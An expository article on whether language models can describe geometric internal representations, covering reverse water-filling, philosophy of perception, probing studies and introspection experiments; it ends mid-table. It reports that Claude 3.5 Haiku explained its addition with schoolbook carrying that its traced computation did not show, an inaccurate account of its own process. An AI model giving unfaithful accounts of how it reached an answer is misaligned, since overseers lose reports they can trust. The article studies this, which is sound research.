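Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, which lowers the cost. The best strategy is then reverse water-filling. Lecture slides from Linköping University explain it as choosing a level λ and describing only the components whose variance is above that level:

R = Σ max( 0, ½ log₂(σᵢ²/λ) )

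Each described component ends up with the same error, λ. The others get no bits, so their whole variance counts as error.

Suppose that 100 of the 4,000 dimensions share 80% of the variance equally and the other 3,900 share the remaining 20% equally. An FVE of 0.75 requires 2 bits for each of the 100 strong dimensions and none for the rest, a total of 200 bits instead of 4,000. An FVE of 0.90 also requires bits for the weak dimensions, and the total rises to about 2,400.

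Ji and colleagues point out that n characters from an alphabet of 256 carry at most 8n bits, so a paragraph of 600 characters carries at most 4,800. But much of English prose is predictable, and it carries only about one bit per character, or about 600 bits for the paragraph. With an ideal code, 600 bits would achieve an FVE of 0.19 if all 4,000 dimensions had equal variance and 0.81 in the uneven example. Real activations could need fewer bits, because Gaussian quantities are the hardest to compress for a given variance. However, ordinary prose is not an ideal code for activations, so a decoder that writes readable English will probably fall short of these figures.

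A report with a high FVE can also leave out what a reader wants to know. Reverse water-filling drops the components with the least variance first, whatever they represent. If the plane of the weekday circle had little variance, the most efficient report could omit the day. The word-linked directions that Anthropic found in Claude have little variance but a large effect on what the model names.

### What a numeral leaves to the listener

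A listener can tell that "103" means Wednesday only if they know that a full turn is 360, that Monday is at 0, and which way the days run. If they know that 0 falls on one of the seven days, but know neither which day nor which way the days run, the numeral has 14 possible readings. One sentence can explain these conventions for all later reports.

Philosophers have noticed a similar problem with perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) describes Christopher Peacocke's argument that people see distances without units. Someone can see exactly how far away a chair is without seeing the distance in inches or centimetres, but they have to choose a unit to report it as a number. The weekday circle also has no degrees until researchers add them.

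Agreeing on where the circle lies in activation space takes far more bits. Its two directions, v₁ and v₂, contain 8,000 numbers in total, which take 128,000 bits at 16 bits each. These numbers are specific to one model.

Ji and colleagues also discuss a measure of loss that accounts for how hard it is to reconstruct the state from the report. This measure is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that reconstructs the state x given the report y. In their example, Bob thinks about Beethoven whenever Alice thinks about tennis. Bob's thought identifies Alice's statistically, so the conditional entropy is low, but someone who had only Bob's thought and did not know about the pairing would find it hard to reconstruct hers. Something similar holds for two models that represent the weekdays as circles in different planes. One model's activation identifies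 the day in the other, but reconstructing the other's vector also requires the map between the planes.

The sentence "The days form a circle in this plane" conveys the similarity structure to a listener who knows geometry and assumes even spacing, because the relative distances between all seven days follow from the word "circle". The words "this plane" only name the embedding, unless the listener can find the plane. A researcher with the model's weights could find it from a few lines specifying which sentences to run, which layer to read and which principal components to keep. For that researcher, a few hundred characters replace 128,000 bits. A reader without the model learns only that such a plane exists.

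### Shades, concepts and "that shade"

In 1982 Gareth Evans questioned whether people have as many colour concepts as there are shades they can tell apart. Someone may see that two chips, red₂₇ and red₂₉, differ slightly but have only the concept "red" for both. Many philosophers have concluded that experience has nonconceptual content, meaning that it represents the world more finely than the person's concepts do. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether pointing phrases such as "this plane" count as concepts.

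John McDowell replied that people do have a concept for every shade they see, because they can say "that shade". *Kelly and McDowell on Perceptual Content* quotes his explanation that "the demonstrative exploits the presence of the sample". On this view, going from seeing red₂₇ to believing that something is red loses detail because it replaces a more specific concept with a less specific one.

Critics' main objection is that a genuine concept must remain usable after the sample has gone, at least for a while. Diana Raffman assembled evidence that memory for shades is coarser than the ability to tell them apart, so a person can often see a shade precisely and fail to recognise it moments later. Some of McDowell's defenders reject or weaken the memory requirement. Other critics object to the order of explanation, because a person has to see the colour before "that colour" can refer to anything.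 Settegast (2023), in *Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism of experience*, argues that critics have underestimated McDowell's reply.

Who is right matters little for communication. Even if "that shade" expresses a perfectly precise concept, a listener must see the sample to know which shade is meant. Over the telephone, a listener would learn more from "greenish blue".

Part of this debate applies to activations without assuming that language models have experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses states that play a role in processing but are not experiences. For instance, theories of early vision say that the visual system represents "zero-crossings", a mathematical sign of an edge, although most people who can see have never heard of them. A system can therefore represent a quantity for which it has no word. Raffman's comparison also applies, because researchers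 can compare the distinctions a model uses with the ones it makes in its reports.

Her point about memory applies less well to language models, because attention can keep the "sample" available to the model while it writes, though not to its reader. Arguments about what a shade looks like, or how seeing it justifies a belief, have no clear counterpart for models.

Ji and colleagues' account of ineffability divides in a similar way. They describe a chain from conscious experience S through a state of working memory A to a verbal report M. No step can restore what an earlier one lost, so

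H(S|M) ≥ H(S|A)

This inequality is a general fact about information, so it applies to an activation, the part of it that reaches the processes behind a report, and the resulting text. It doesn't show whether more information is lost before it reaches those processes or when it is put into words.

Ji and colleagues attribute the large loss in brains to recurrent loops between neurons, which pull brain activity into a limited number of stable patterns, called attractors. In their account, words label these patterns. A transformer has no such loops within the single pass that produces a token. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) interprets Anthropic's word-related directions as a limited-capacity workspace within one pass, but notes that this does not establish recurrence. Such a workspace would be another kind of bottleneck. Ji and colleagues also contrast the bits in a sentence with the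 roughly 100 billion neurons in a brain. This suggests a large loss but doesn't measure it, since experience may depend on only a small part of what the neurons do.

### Passing concepts between models

Bit counts show how much a message could carry, but not whether a real sender and receiver would manage it. In October 2026, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested this with a procedure they call a reconstruction bottleneck:

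1. A sender model gets a prompt describing a concept, such as "the joke ends with a surprise", and labels a set of texts yes or no.
2. A receiver model sees only the texts and labels, and writes a prompt that could have produced them.
3. The sender follows the receiver's prompt on new texts, and the researchers compare the result with the labels from the original prompt.

The score is the mutual information between the two sets of labels. Its maximum is 1 bit per text, or less if the original labels are mostly yes or mostly no. As a reference level, the researchers used simple rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. On tasks with human labels, higher-scoring prompts also tended to match those labels better, with correlations of 0.37–0.68.

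A poor score might only mean that the original prompt was badly written, so Spangher and colleagues searched for the best prompt for each concept. They collected short instructions that reliably improved the labels and combined them. To estimate how much undiscovered instructions might add, they looked at how often the search returned instructions it had already found.

They applied the method to 1,270 concepts from eight fields, including humour, creative writing, peer review and patents. The 14 models came from five families and had 1.2 billion to 73 billion parameters. For each concept, they plotted transmission against the models' general capability, then sorted the curves into three groups.

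| Group | Concepts | Content found more often in this group |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the reference level | 321 | Local patterns, such as a set-up and punchline |
| Still rising | 884 | Patterns across a whole text, such as consistent worldbuilding |
| Levels off below the reference | 65 | Identity and social groups, such as a comic voice |

Several attempts to improve transmission of the 65 bounded concepts failed. Giving the receiver 90 labelled texts instead of 30 did not help, and all 65 stayed below the reference level with GPT-5.6, a much stronger model than the other 14. The researchers also tried adding four labelled examples to the sender's prompt for 449 concepts. The average gain was 0.006 bits in two of the larger models, and the scores of three smaller ones fell slightly. Only four concepts improved clearly in both of the larger models, about as many as would be expected by chance.

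These limits depend on who is communicating. Spangher and colleagues found studies of human agreement for 37 of the bounded concepts, and people agreed moderately or strongly on 76% of them. For example, trained annotators largely agree on whom a dark-humour meme targets. The researchers also found studies for 679 concepts in the other two groups, and people agreed poorly on 53% of those. A concept that one family of models cannot pass on may therefore still be expressible in words. The researchers suspect that the models lack the social knowledge behind the bounded concepts, in which case better wording would not have helped.

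The large "still rising" group may also include concepts whose scores will level off below the reference level. A straight line fitted the group's scores better than a curve that levels off, but the score has a maximum, so all of them must level off eventually. The sorting of individual concepts is uncertain too. When the researchers resampled the data, 163 of the 1,270 concepts had less than a 60% chance of landing in the same group. A sender that consistently applies the wrong rule can also score well, as long as the receiver can work out that rule.

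All 1,270 concepts are yes-or-no judgements about texts, not positions on a curve, so the results don't show whether a model can communicate an angle. The closest evidence comes from the rules that a program can check. Some of these rules involve numerical thresholds, and the best models transmit the rules well enough to serve as the reference.

### The claim that language cannot carry quantities

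In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue for the much stronger claim that describing data in language destroys information that no model, however large, can recover. All three are affiliated with the company Duo Dimensio, and they propose a different class of models trained directly on quantitative records.

Their argument uses the same chain as Ji and colleagues' inequality, from data to description to answer. Suppose that a question has m possible answers and that the description leaves η bits of uncertainty about the right one. Then any model that sees only the description makes errors with a probability of at least

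(η − 1) / log₂(m − 1)

In the example of the angle to the nearest degree, with "Wednesday" as the description, m is 360 and η is 5.7, so the error rate must be at least 55%. The true rate is about 98%, because even the best guess picks one of about 51 equally likely degrees. That rate is consistent with the theorem, and a larger model would not lower it.

If the description is "103°", however, η is zero and the theorem imposes no limit. Numerals, tables and formulas count as language here because a language model can read and write them. The formula cos(2πk/7), with k running from 0 to 6, gives the exact horizontal coordinates of seven evenly spaced days, which no finite list of decimals could do. The theorem applies to descriptions that leave out the information needed to answer the question, but it does not show that every description must leave it out.

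Vandeventer and colleagues cite experiments in which people tried to match wines to other people's descriptions of them, often doing little better than chance. They attribute the lost information to the act of description. But the describers and matchers may also have used words such as "dry" or "heavy" differently. A shared scale, such as grams of sugar per litre, would reduce that problem.

They accept that putting the numbers themselves into a model's prompt works for small problems. They reply partly that the model learned to interpret numbers from human descriptions. That is a reason to expect weaknesses, but text can teach a model a good deal of quantitative structure. The number helix and the map of the night sky both come from models trained mainly on text.

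They also reply that prompts do not solve every practical problem. A model may give different answers to the same question, its confidence may not match its accuracy, and nobody can trace its answer back to particular records. These criticisms concern how language models produce answers, and would apply even if the text contained every relevant number.

Their other reply is that a company's network can generate more than a million connections a day, too many to fit in a prompt. Reporting a complete activation poses a milder version of this problem because it would mean listing thousands of coordinates, while a single angle takes three digits.

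## Using a geometric representation versus describing it

A model can write text that depends on an angle without stating the angle. Suppose someone asks a model to rate the similarity of two days of the week, for each of the 21 possible pairs. None of the answers mentions a circle. But if the ratings fall as the days get further apart, and Sunday and Monday score as high as Monday and Tuesday, anyone who collects the ratings can use them to arrange the days in a circle.

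### Shapes in pooled answers

Psychologists have long used this method on people. They turn each rating into a dissimilarity d, then use multidimensional scaling (MDS) to find positions y for the items that minimise

Σ ( dᵢⱼ − ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ )²

Ordinary multidimensional scaling (MDS) places similar items close together and requires the user to specify only the number of dimensions, whereas Tiblias and colleagues specified a shape and looked for it in activations.

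Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, applied the method to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models read text descriptions, such as hex codes for colours, and rated each pair from 0 to 1. The researchers averaged ten ratings per pair. Every prompt also contained three pairs with human ratings, so that the models would answer with a number. The table shows how well the averages correlated with human data.

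| Sense | Correlation | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human raters agreed with each other at only 0.46.

MDS of GPT-4's similarity ratings arranged colours in the familiar colour wheel. For pitch, rated similarity fell as the interval grew but jumped at 12 semitones, an octave, where the frequency doubles. A three-dimensional map of GPT-3's pitch ratings was a helix with one turn per octave. The researchers had first averaged the ratings of all pairs with the same interval, which makes similarity depend only on the interval. Karkada and colleagues showed that this kind of symmetry produces regular curves, so the averaging partly explains why the helix is so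 regular, although the jump at the octave came from the ratings themselves.

These shapes come from the model's answers, and its activations may or may not share them. A model could compare colors by the digits of their hex codes, which state the amounts of red, green and blue, and it could have learned about octaves from music textbooks. When asked to explain its ratings, GPT-4 wrote about octaves, frequency ratios and hue, much as a textbook would.

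MDS can also hide structure that a map can't represent. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, but a similarity rating may depend on which item comes first. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on applying cognitive science to these models, cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's argument that human similarity judgements break the rules that distances must follow.

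Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, looked for the same shapes in the activations of small open models. They found a colour ring, an arc for pitch and a map of tastes, all resembling those of human perception. The colour ring was clearest in the early-middle layers and faded towards the output. The arc doesn't contradict the pitch helix, because a two-dimensional map cannot show a helix. Singh and Chopra did not test whether the models use these shapes.

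### Ratings from newer models

In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025), Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues collected ratings for all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. This took a million prompts for each of six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They compared the ratings with two distances. The numerical distance is essentially

d = 1 − smaller number / larger number

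The edit distance between two numbers is how many digits someone must change, add or delete to turn one into the other. For 100 and 200, the numerical distance is 0.5 and the edit distance is 1. The table shows the average share of the variation in ratings that each distance explained.

| Prompt | Both distances | Numerical only | Edit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
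| Numbers marked as integers | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| Numbers marked as text strings | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The mixture varied between models. For plain numbers, numerical distance alone explained 78% of the variation for Llama 3.1 70B and edit distance 11%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 43% and 36%.

Edit distance places 36 closer to 46 than to 41, and the number helix can too, so such ratings can't show which of the two produced them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained probes to read numerical distance and edit distance just before the model gave its rating. The numerical-distance probe correlated at 0.92 with numerical distance and 0.39 with edit distance. Because this probe read only the distance between two numbers, it doesn't show the shape on which the numbers lie.

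A shape recovered from answers to one kind of question may also poorly predict answers to another. In one problem the researchers used, a chemist needs a concentration of 785 parts per million and can choose between test tubes with 685 and 791. Llama 3.1 70B picked the wrong tube, the one with more matching digits, in 11% of such problems. GPT-4o did so in 0.02%, although its ratings depended much more on digits than Llama's did.

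Newer models are similarly uneven with colour. Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, gave images to eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had useful colour words but were weak at some fine comparisons. When estimating the colour temperature of light, those three were off by 715–1,056 kelvin on average, which is about the difference between a warm household bulb and a neutral white one.

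### Maps from answers and maps from probes

In 2025, a blogger writing as henry extracted world maps from dozens of models. The post, *how does a blind model see the earth*, describes giving a model one pair of coordinates at a time and asking it to reply only "Land" or "Water". A two-degree grid has about 16,200 points. Each pixel's brightness came from the model's probability of "Land" or, where probabilities weren't available, from the share of "Land" in a few repeated answers.

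The smallest Qwen 2.5 model, with 500 million parameters, called everything land. The 7-billion-parameter model produced smooth blobs of land roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania should be, and larger models produced recognisable coastlines. The smooth blobs are evidence against pure memorisation of place names, which would have produced specks of land around cities. As one commenter objected, training data contains long tables of coordinates, but a model still has to generalise from them to produce a continent-sized blob.

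Henry asked each question in a separate conversation, so no model ever had the map in its context. He chose this method over asking for a drawing because a drawing might be a stock caricature. Other commenters thought the method underestimated the models, since someone may know the shape of Africa well and still be bad at latitudes.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) recovered a map of places from a language model's activations. They ran 39,585 place names through Llama 2 and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activation at the end of its name. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes reached an R² of 0.91 for places worldwide, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.36 for places in New York City.

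A probe can learn some geography from its training labels rather than from the model. If a model only had a separate direction for each country, the probe could learn where each country lies and place every city at its country's centre. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the training data. For each city, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the city's true location than it put the city itself. This share rose from 7% to 16% when the city's country was left out. Random guessing would give 50%. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the model has its own spatial coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them to real ones.

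The person who trains the probe also chooses the form of the map. For example, jacob_drori, in *there is a globe in your llm*, trained probes to predict positions on a three-dimensional globe instead of a flat atlas. As a precaution, researchers can also try the same decoding on fixed word vectors, as *World Properties without World Models* (2026) does with vectors trained on Wikipedia. If those vectors contain some of the same geography, that part could come from which words occur together.

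Answers and probes are both less accurate at smaller scales. In *GPSBench* (2026), models given coordinates named the right country in 59–97% of cases, depending on the model, but the right city in only 1–23%. Probes similarly do worse on places in New York than on places around the world. But the probes were tested on different models and predict coordinates from names, while the *GPSBench* questions require names from coordinates, so this comparison can't show whether detail in the activations is lost in the answers.

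*Revealing economic facts* (2025) makes a more direct comparison. It estimates economic statistics both from language models' activations, using linear models, and from the language models' text answers. Its subtitle, "LLMs know more than they say", states the conclusion. Part of the linear models' advantage may come from the labelled examples used to fit them, which provide the scale of the answers.

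### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In the cases so far, the models used what they represented, but nobody asked them how. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it adds 36 and 59, after tracing the calculation themselves. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the calculation follows two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the sum and one that works out its last digit. In the detailed trace, features on the first path for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. On the second, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model doesn't need to carry the one.

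When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach. The trace of "95" in this conversation showed the same two paths as before. The model does combine the 6 and the 9, as it said, but the trace shows no carrying and no separate addition of the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide.

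To work out how Haiku computes the sum, the researchers replaced its MLP layers with a network of sparse features, similar to an SAE, trained to reproduce those layers' outputs. They labelled the features that were active on the sum and calculated how much each contributed to later features and to the answer. They then suppressed some of these features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the features for the inputs' approximate values disturbed the estimate of the sum but did not affect the last-digit path, as their account predicts.

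This substitute reproduced the layers with an error of about 22%, and the method does not explain why attention heads attend where they do. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation and may introduce artefacts. The part it misses could include a carry. The "two paths" are also only one of several ways to describe the computation. The researchers note that their approximate and exact features resemble low- and high-precision versions of the Clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed. A model that said it had turned several circles might therefore be as correct as one that said it had used two paths.

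### Arithmetic in other models

Other models may add differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, and changing the units circuit altered only the units digit of the answer. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found that linear probes could read carries in Llama 3 8B. The explanation "I carried the 1" might therefore be more accurate for some models than for Haiku.

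Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tested carries directly in Olmo 3 7B, an open model with published versions from successive stages of training. Probes could read the carries from the model's activations. Dalton then took pairs of problems that differed in one carry and swapped the part of the activation that seemed to hold it. This should have changed one digit of the answer. On 64 pairs, one method gave the predicted answer 12.5% of the time in the final model, and another never did. The model may not use the carry that the probes read, or the swaps may have targeted the wrong place.

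A carry that the model has written down can become part of the computation, because later tokens attend to it. Dalton had the model write out its steps before answering, then blocked its attention to individual statements. In the final model, blocking statements about carries changed later predictions more than blocking comparable random statements. "I carried the 1" could therefore be true when the model has written out its steps, even if it would be false after a one-word answer.

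These experiments examine the computation without asking the models to describe it. *Explaining arithmetic failure in LLMs* (2026) instead interviews a leading model about its mistakes without examining its computation. The model said that its arithmetic produces plausible language patterns rather than calculating. This description fits poorly with the number helices and addition circuits found in other models, but it closely matches what many people have written about language models, so the model may have been repeating a popular opinion.

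### Why a correct sentence is weak evidence

The error in Haiku's explanation revealed where the explanation came from, but a correct explanation can come from the same kind of source without showing it. Engels and colleagues published their weekday circles in 2024, and the training data of later models may include that result. Asked how it represents the days of the week, such a model can answer "on a circle" by recalling a fact it learned in training. It could also infer a circle from the fact that the days repeat every week.

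The value of such a statement as evidence depends on how likely the model would be to make it if its days were arranged differently. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(says "circle" | circle) / P(says "circle" | no circle)

If the model would say "circle" 95% of the time in either case, the fraction is 1 and the statement provides no evidence. Asking again or asking for more detail doesn't help if the details come from the same papers. A recited answer would also repeat the literature's mistakes, such as the early suggestion that the weekday circle is continuous.

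### Tests for a grounded description

A better test changes the representation but not the prompt. Researchers could steer a model so that its representations of the weekdays lie on a line, or so that Tuesday and Friday trade places, and then ask it to describe the arrangement. If the model were only reciting what it learned in training, its answer would stay the same. Experiments that inject a concept into a model's activations use the same approach with single words. The model should describe the arrangement before it answers any calendar questions, because otherwise it could infer the change from its own strange answers.

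*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a related effect in models trained to explain their own behaviour using a fixed set of target explanations. As the models' behaviour drifted, their explanations matched the new behaviour rather than the targets. No comparable result exists yet for the shape of a representation.

Descriptions should also differ between models whose geometry differs. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B would be a good pair to test, since their number ratings gave very different weight to shared digits. Researchers would need access to GPT-4o's activations, though, to confirm that the difference is internal. A model's errors are especially useful for this kind of test, because the model is unlikely to have read about them. One commenter on henry's maps suggested asking each model to draw the world and checking whether the drawing contains the same mistakes as its land-and-water answers.

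A third requirement is that the model describes itself better than an outside model does with the same text. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) calls this possible advantage privileged access. Beating one outside model may not be enough, since that model could be weak. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a stricter proposal, in which the model must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. For "my weekdays lie on a circle", the third party could guess based on a calendar.

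The table applies the three tests to different ways in which a model could arrive at a correct description.

| Source of the description | Changes with the representation | Differs with the geometry of the model | Beats an outside model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published finding | no | no | no |
| Reasoning that weeks repeat | no | no | no |
| The model's earlier answers in the conversation | if those answers changed | if those answers differ | no |
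| A silent simulation of what it would answer | if its answers would change | if its answers would differ | yes |
| The representation itself | yes | yes | yes |

A model can pass all three by silently simulating its own answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* makes this point about experiments in which models predict their own outputs. The model has an advantage because an outsider cannot run the simulation, but it only has to produce an answer internally and read off some property of it, which doesn't require representing its own computation. The paper also discusses an experiment in which models stated how heavily they had weighted each attribute in a choice. Their statements correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove the choices. The researchers who ran it accept that such weights are stable traits and may reveal little about the computation behind any single answer.

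Comparing models reveals a firm limit on how well they can describe their embeddings. Elhage and colleagues describe a rotation that turns a model into a second model with different activations but identical behaviour. If asked which coordinates hold the weekday circle, both models would give the same answer, although the correct answer differs between them. No training could make that answer right for both. The argument doesn't apply to relations that the rotation preserves, such as the angle between the planes for weekdays and months.

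### Whether "Wednesday" is a report of the state

None of these tests applies very naturally to the simplest answers, such as a model saying "Wednesday" when asked the day of a meeting it has read about.

There is a good case for calling this a faithful report of the activation. When Engels and colleagues changed the day on the circle, the answers changed with it, so the answer depends on the activation in the right way. If they had steered a model from Wednesday to Friday and it had answered "Friday", the answer would have been wrong about the meeting but right about the activation. People also report many of their own states by talking about the world. To find out whether they believe it will rain, they usually look at the sky. And if Llama has only seven weekday states, the word "Wednesday" completely identifies one of them.

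The case against counting "Wednesday" as a description of the geometry is that the answer is about a meeting. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes introspection as attending to one's mental states rather than to the things in the world they concern. A thermometer's reading depends on the height of its mercury, but the reading is about the room, and an electric thermometer would give the same one. Similarly, a model that gave each weekday its own direction instead of arranging them in a circle would also answer "Wednesday", so the answer gives the day without describing the circle.

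The two sides mostly disagree about what a report has to be about. Someone who wants to know which day is active can accept the model's ordinary answer, provided interventions have shown that the answer depends on the activation. Finding out how the model stores or calculates the day from its report requires a self-description, and Haiku's account of 36 + 59 shows that a self-description can be far from the actual computation even when the answer is correct.

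## Introspection experiments and numeric self-ratings

A model's statements about its own activations are harder to check than its answers about a text, so researchers have built experiments in which they know the right answer in advance. In some, they change an activation and ask the model whether anything happened. In others, they measure an activation and ask the model to predict the measurement.

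### Injected concepts

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, introduced the best-known experiment of the first kind. It starts with a direction that represents a concept, such as volcanoes. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) obtain such a direction by taking the activation at the end of "Tell me about volcanoes" and subtracting the average for many other words. Adding a multiple of this direction to a model's activations injects the concept without changing the text.

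Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their "mind" on some trials, then asked what they detected. The models sometimes noticed an injection and occasionally named the concept. The experiment also needs trials without an injection, because a model that always says yes would be right on every injection trial. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) states that the production models never reported an injection in 100 such trials.

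In May 2026, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel challenged the usual reading of this result. In Lindsey's design, "someone changed my activations" and "something about this trial is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so the answers can't show which of the two a model detected. *Can LLMs Introspect?* adds a third kind of trial, in which the prompt tells the model it is obsessed with a concept and the researchers don't change its activations.

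Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But they also classified many of the "obsession" prompts as injections. When given a separate answer for manipulation through the text, Llama performed near chance and leaned towards "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the original result and failed the harder version. These models may therefore have detected something odd without detecting that it came from inside.

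Zou and colleagues replied in September 2026 that detecting an anomaly can itself count as introspection, provided that the change is internal, the report depends on it, and the change does not translate directly into the answer. An injected "volcano" direction could fail the last condition by making the word "volcano" more likely. They therefore asked models to locate the injection. Each prompt contained ten labelled words, and the model had to give the label of the word where the direction was injected, or answer "none". The same direction could be injected at any of the ten positions, so the concept alone did not determine the label.

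| Model | Correct position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. Accuracy stayed low when the researchers wrote the concept word into the list instead of injecting it, so unusual text did not produce the same reports. It fell below chance when they injected random directions of the same length. However, the researchers had kept only the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials, so the figures are for favourable cases.

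Naming which of ten positions received an injection takes more information than answering yes or no. But the positions are places in a text, so a model could name the right one every time and still be unable to say how strong the injection was.

### Reporting a position along a direction

Li Ji-An and colleagues come closer to asking the model for an amount. They choose a direction in activation space, measure how far the model's activations for each of many sentences lie along it, and split the measurements into two groups. They then show the model sentences with their group labels and ask it to label a new one. The model can do this if it has access to where its own activations lie along the direction.

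The sentences describe everyday actions, some of them unethical, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. In one version, the direction comes from a linear probe trained to recognise the unethical actions. A model could therefore get the labels right by judging whether the action is unethical, without access to its activations.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* tests this by shuffling the ethical labels before training the probe. The resulting direction has no obvious meaning, but it still divides the activations into two definite groups. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy dropped from well above chance to about what the model would get by always choosing the more common label. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results.

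This control may be too strict. The model has to work out an arbitrary direction among thousands of dimensions from a limited number of examples, so it could fail even if it had access to the relevant activations. A second control avoids this problem. In a version of the task where the direction is a principal component of the activations, linear probes given only the token embeddings predicted the labels at least as well as the model did, so the labels were predictable from the words alone.

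The same objection applies to a related experiment with three levels instead of two. Models had to predict how strongly they favoured a fact they knew, such as Paris being the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt. Llama 3 70B chose the right level for the known fact 46% of the time. A probe given only the token embeddings for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time.

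Two or three levels also give only a coarse test of a model's access to a continuous quantity. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report exact values, either the activation of a single neuron at a given word or the attention weight from one word to another. On ordinary text, the reports correlated strongly with the true values.

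The researchers then replaced the neuron's value during the run and checked whether the report followed the change. For neurons in late layers, at words before the end of the text, the correlation fell to chance. The models had learned to estimate the value from other information that usually accompanies it, which the researchers call causal bypass. For some neurons in early layers, at words near the question, reports followed the altered values, with correlations of up to 0.86. Training on altered values as well as natural ones made the reports much more faithful.

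The model reported these continuous values through a linear output that the researchers had added to its last layer, not through generated text. The experiment shows that a model can learn to pass on a graded internal value, but not that it can put the value into words.

### Readable by a probe but missing from the report

Ferrara altered activations at layer 16 in eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters and asked each model whether anything in its computation had changed. None of them could tell altered runs from unaltered ones. This failure could reflect a lack of access to the altered activations.

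Ferrara tested two of them, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, on 11,216 pairs of runs. The AUROC, which is the probability that an altered run gets a higher score than an unaltered one, was 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Yet linear probes at the altered layer detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, and probes at later layers made no errors on 48 held-out examples. A copy of Qwen trained to report such changes also made no errors in 200 trials, which shows that the test could register a successful report.

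Qwen always answered that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence averaged 0.62 after a change and 0.86 otherwise. Confidence separated the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.647. This was the largest of eight such results, so the true effect may be smaller. The result also concerns only whether a change occurred, even though the confidence ratings were graded.

Zou and colleagues found a mechanism that could produce this kind of gap. In their task, two small groups of attention heads have different jobs:

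- **Router heads** supply the position. There are one or two of them in a later layer of each model. After an injection at the sixth word, they attend to the token just after that word and carry its position to the end of the prompt.
- **Gate heads** influence whether the model names any position at all. The researchers selected 32 of them in the middle layers of each model.

To separate these roles, the researchers combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one word with router-head outputs from an injection at another. The models named the injection position from the router heads' run in 38–40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in only 3–5%. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" much more often, even though the router heads still supplied a position that a probe could read.

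The gate heads also help explain why models located some concepts better than others. Injecting the easier concepts caused only slightly larger changes in the vectors that these heads read. The main difference was that the changes lined up with the heads' queries 1.2 to 1.8 times as well, depending on the model. A large change can therefore go unreported if it points in a direction these heads barely respond to. The same might be true of a shift along a feature manifold, but Zou and colleagues injected only concepts and random directions.

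A probe's success is weaker evidence of lost information than it might seem. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave Olmo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, injected a direction into one, and asked the model which one. They compared the model's answers with a linear probe's at several stages of training.

| Stage of training | Layer of the injection | Probe | Model's answer |
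|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

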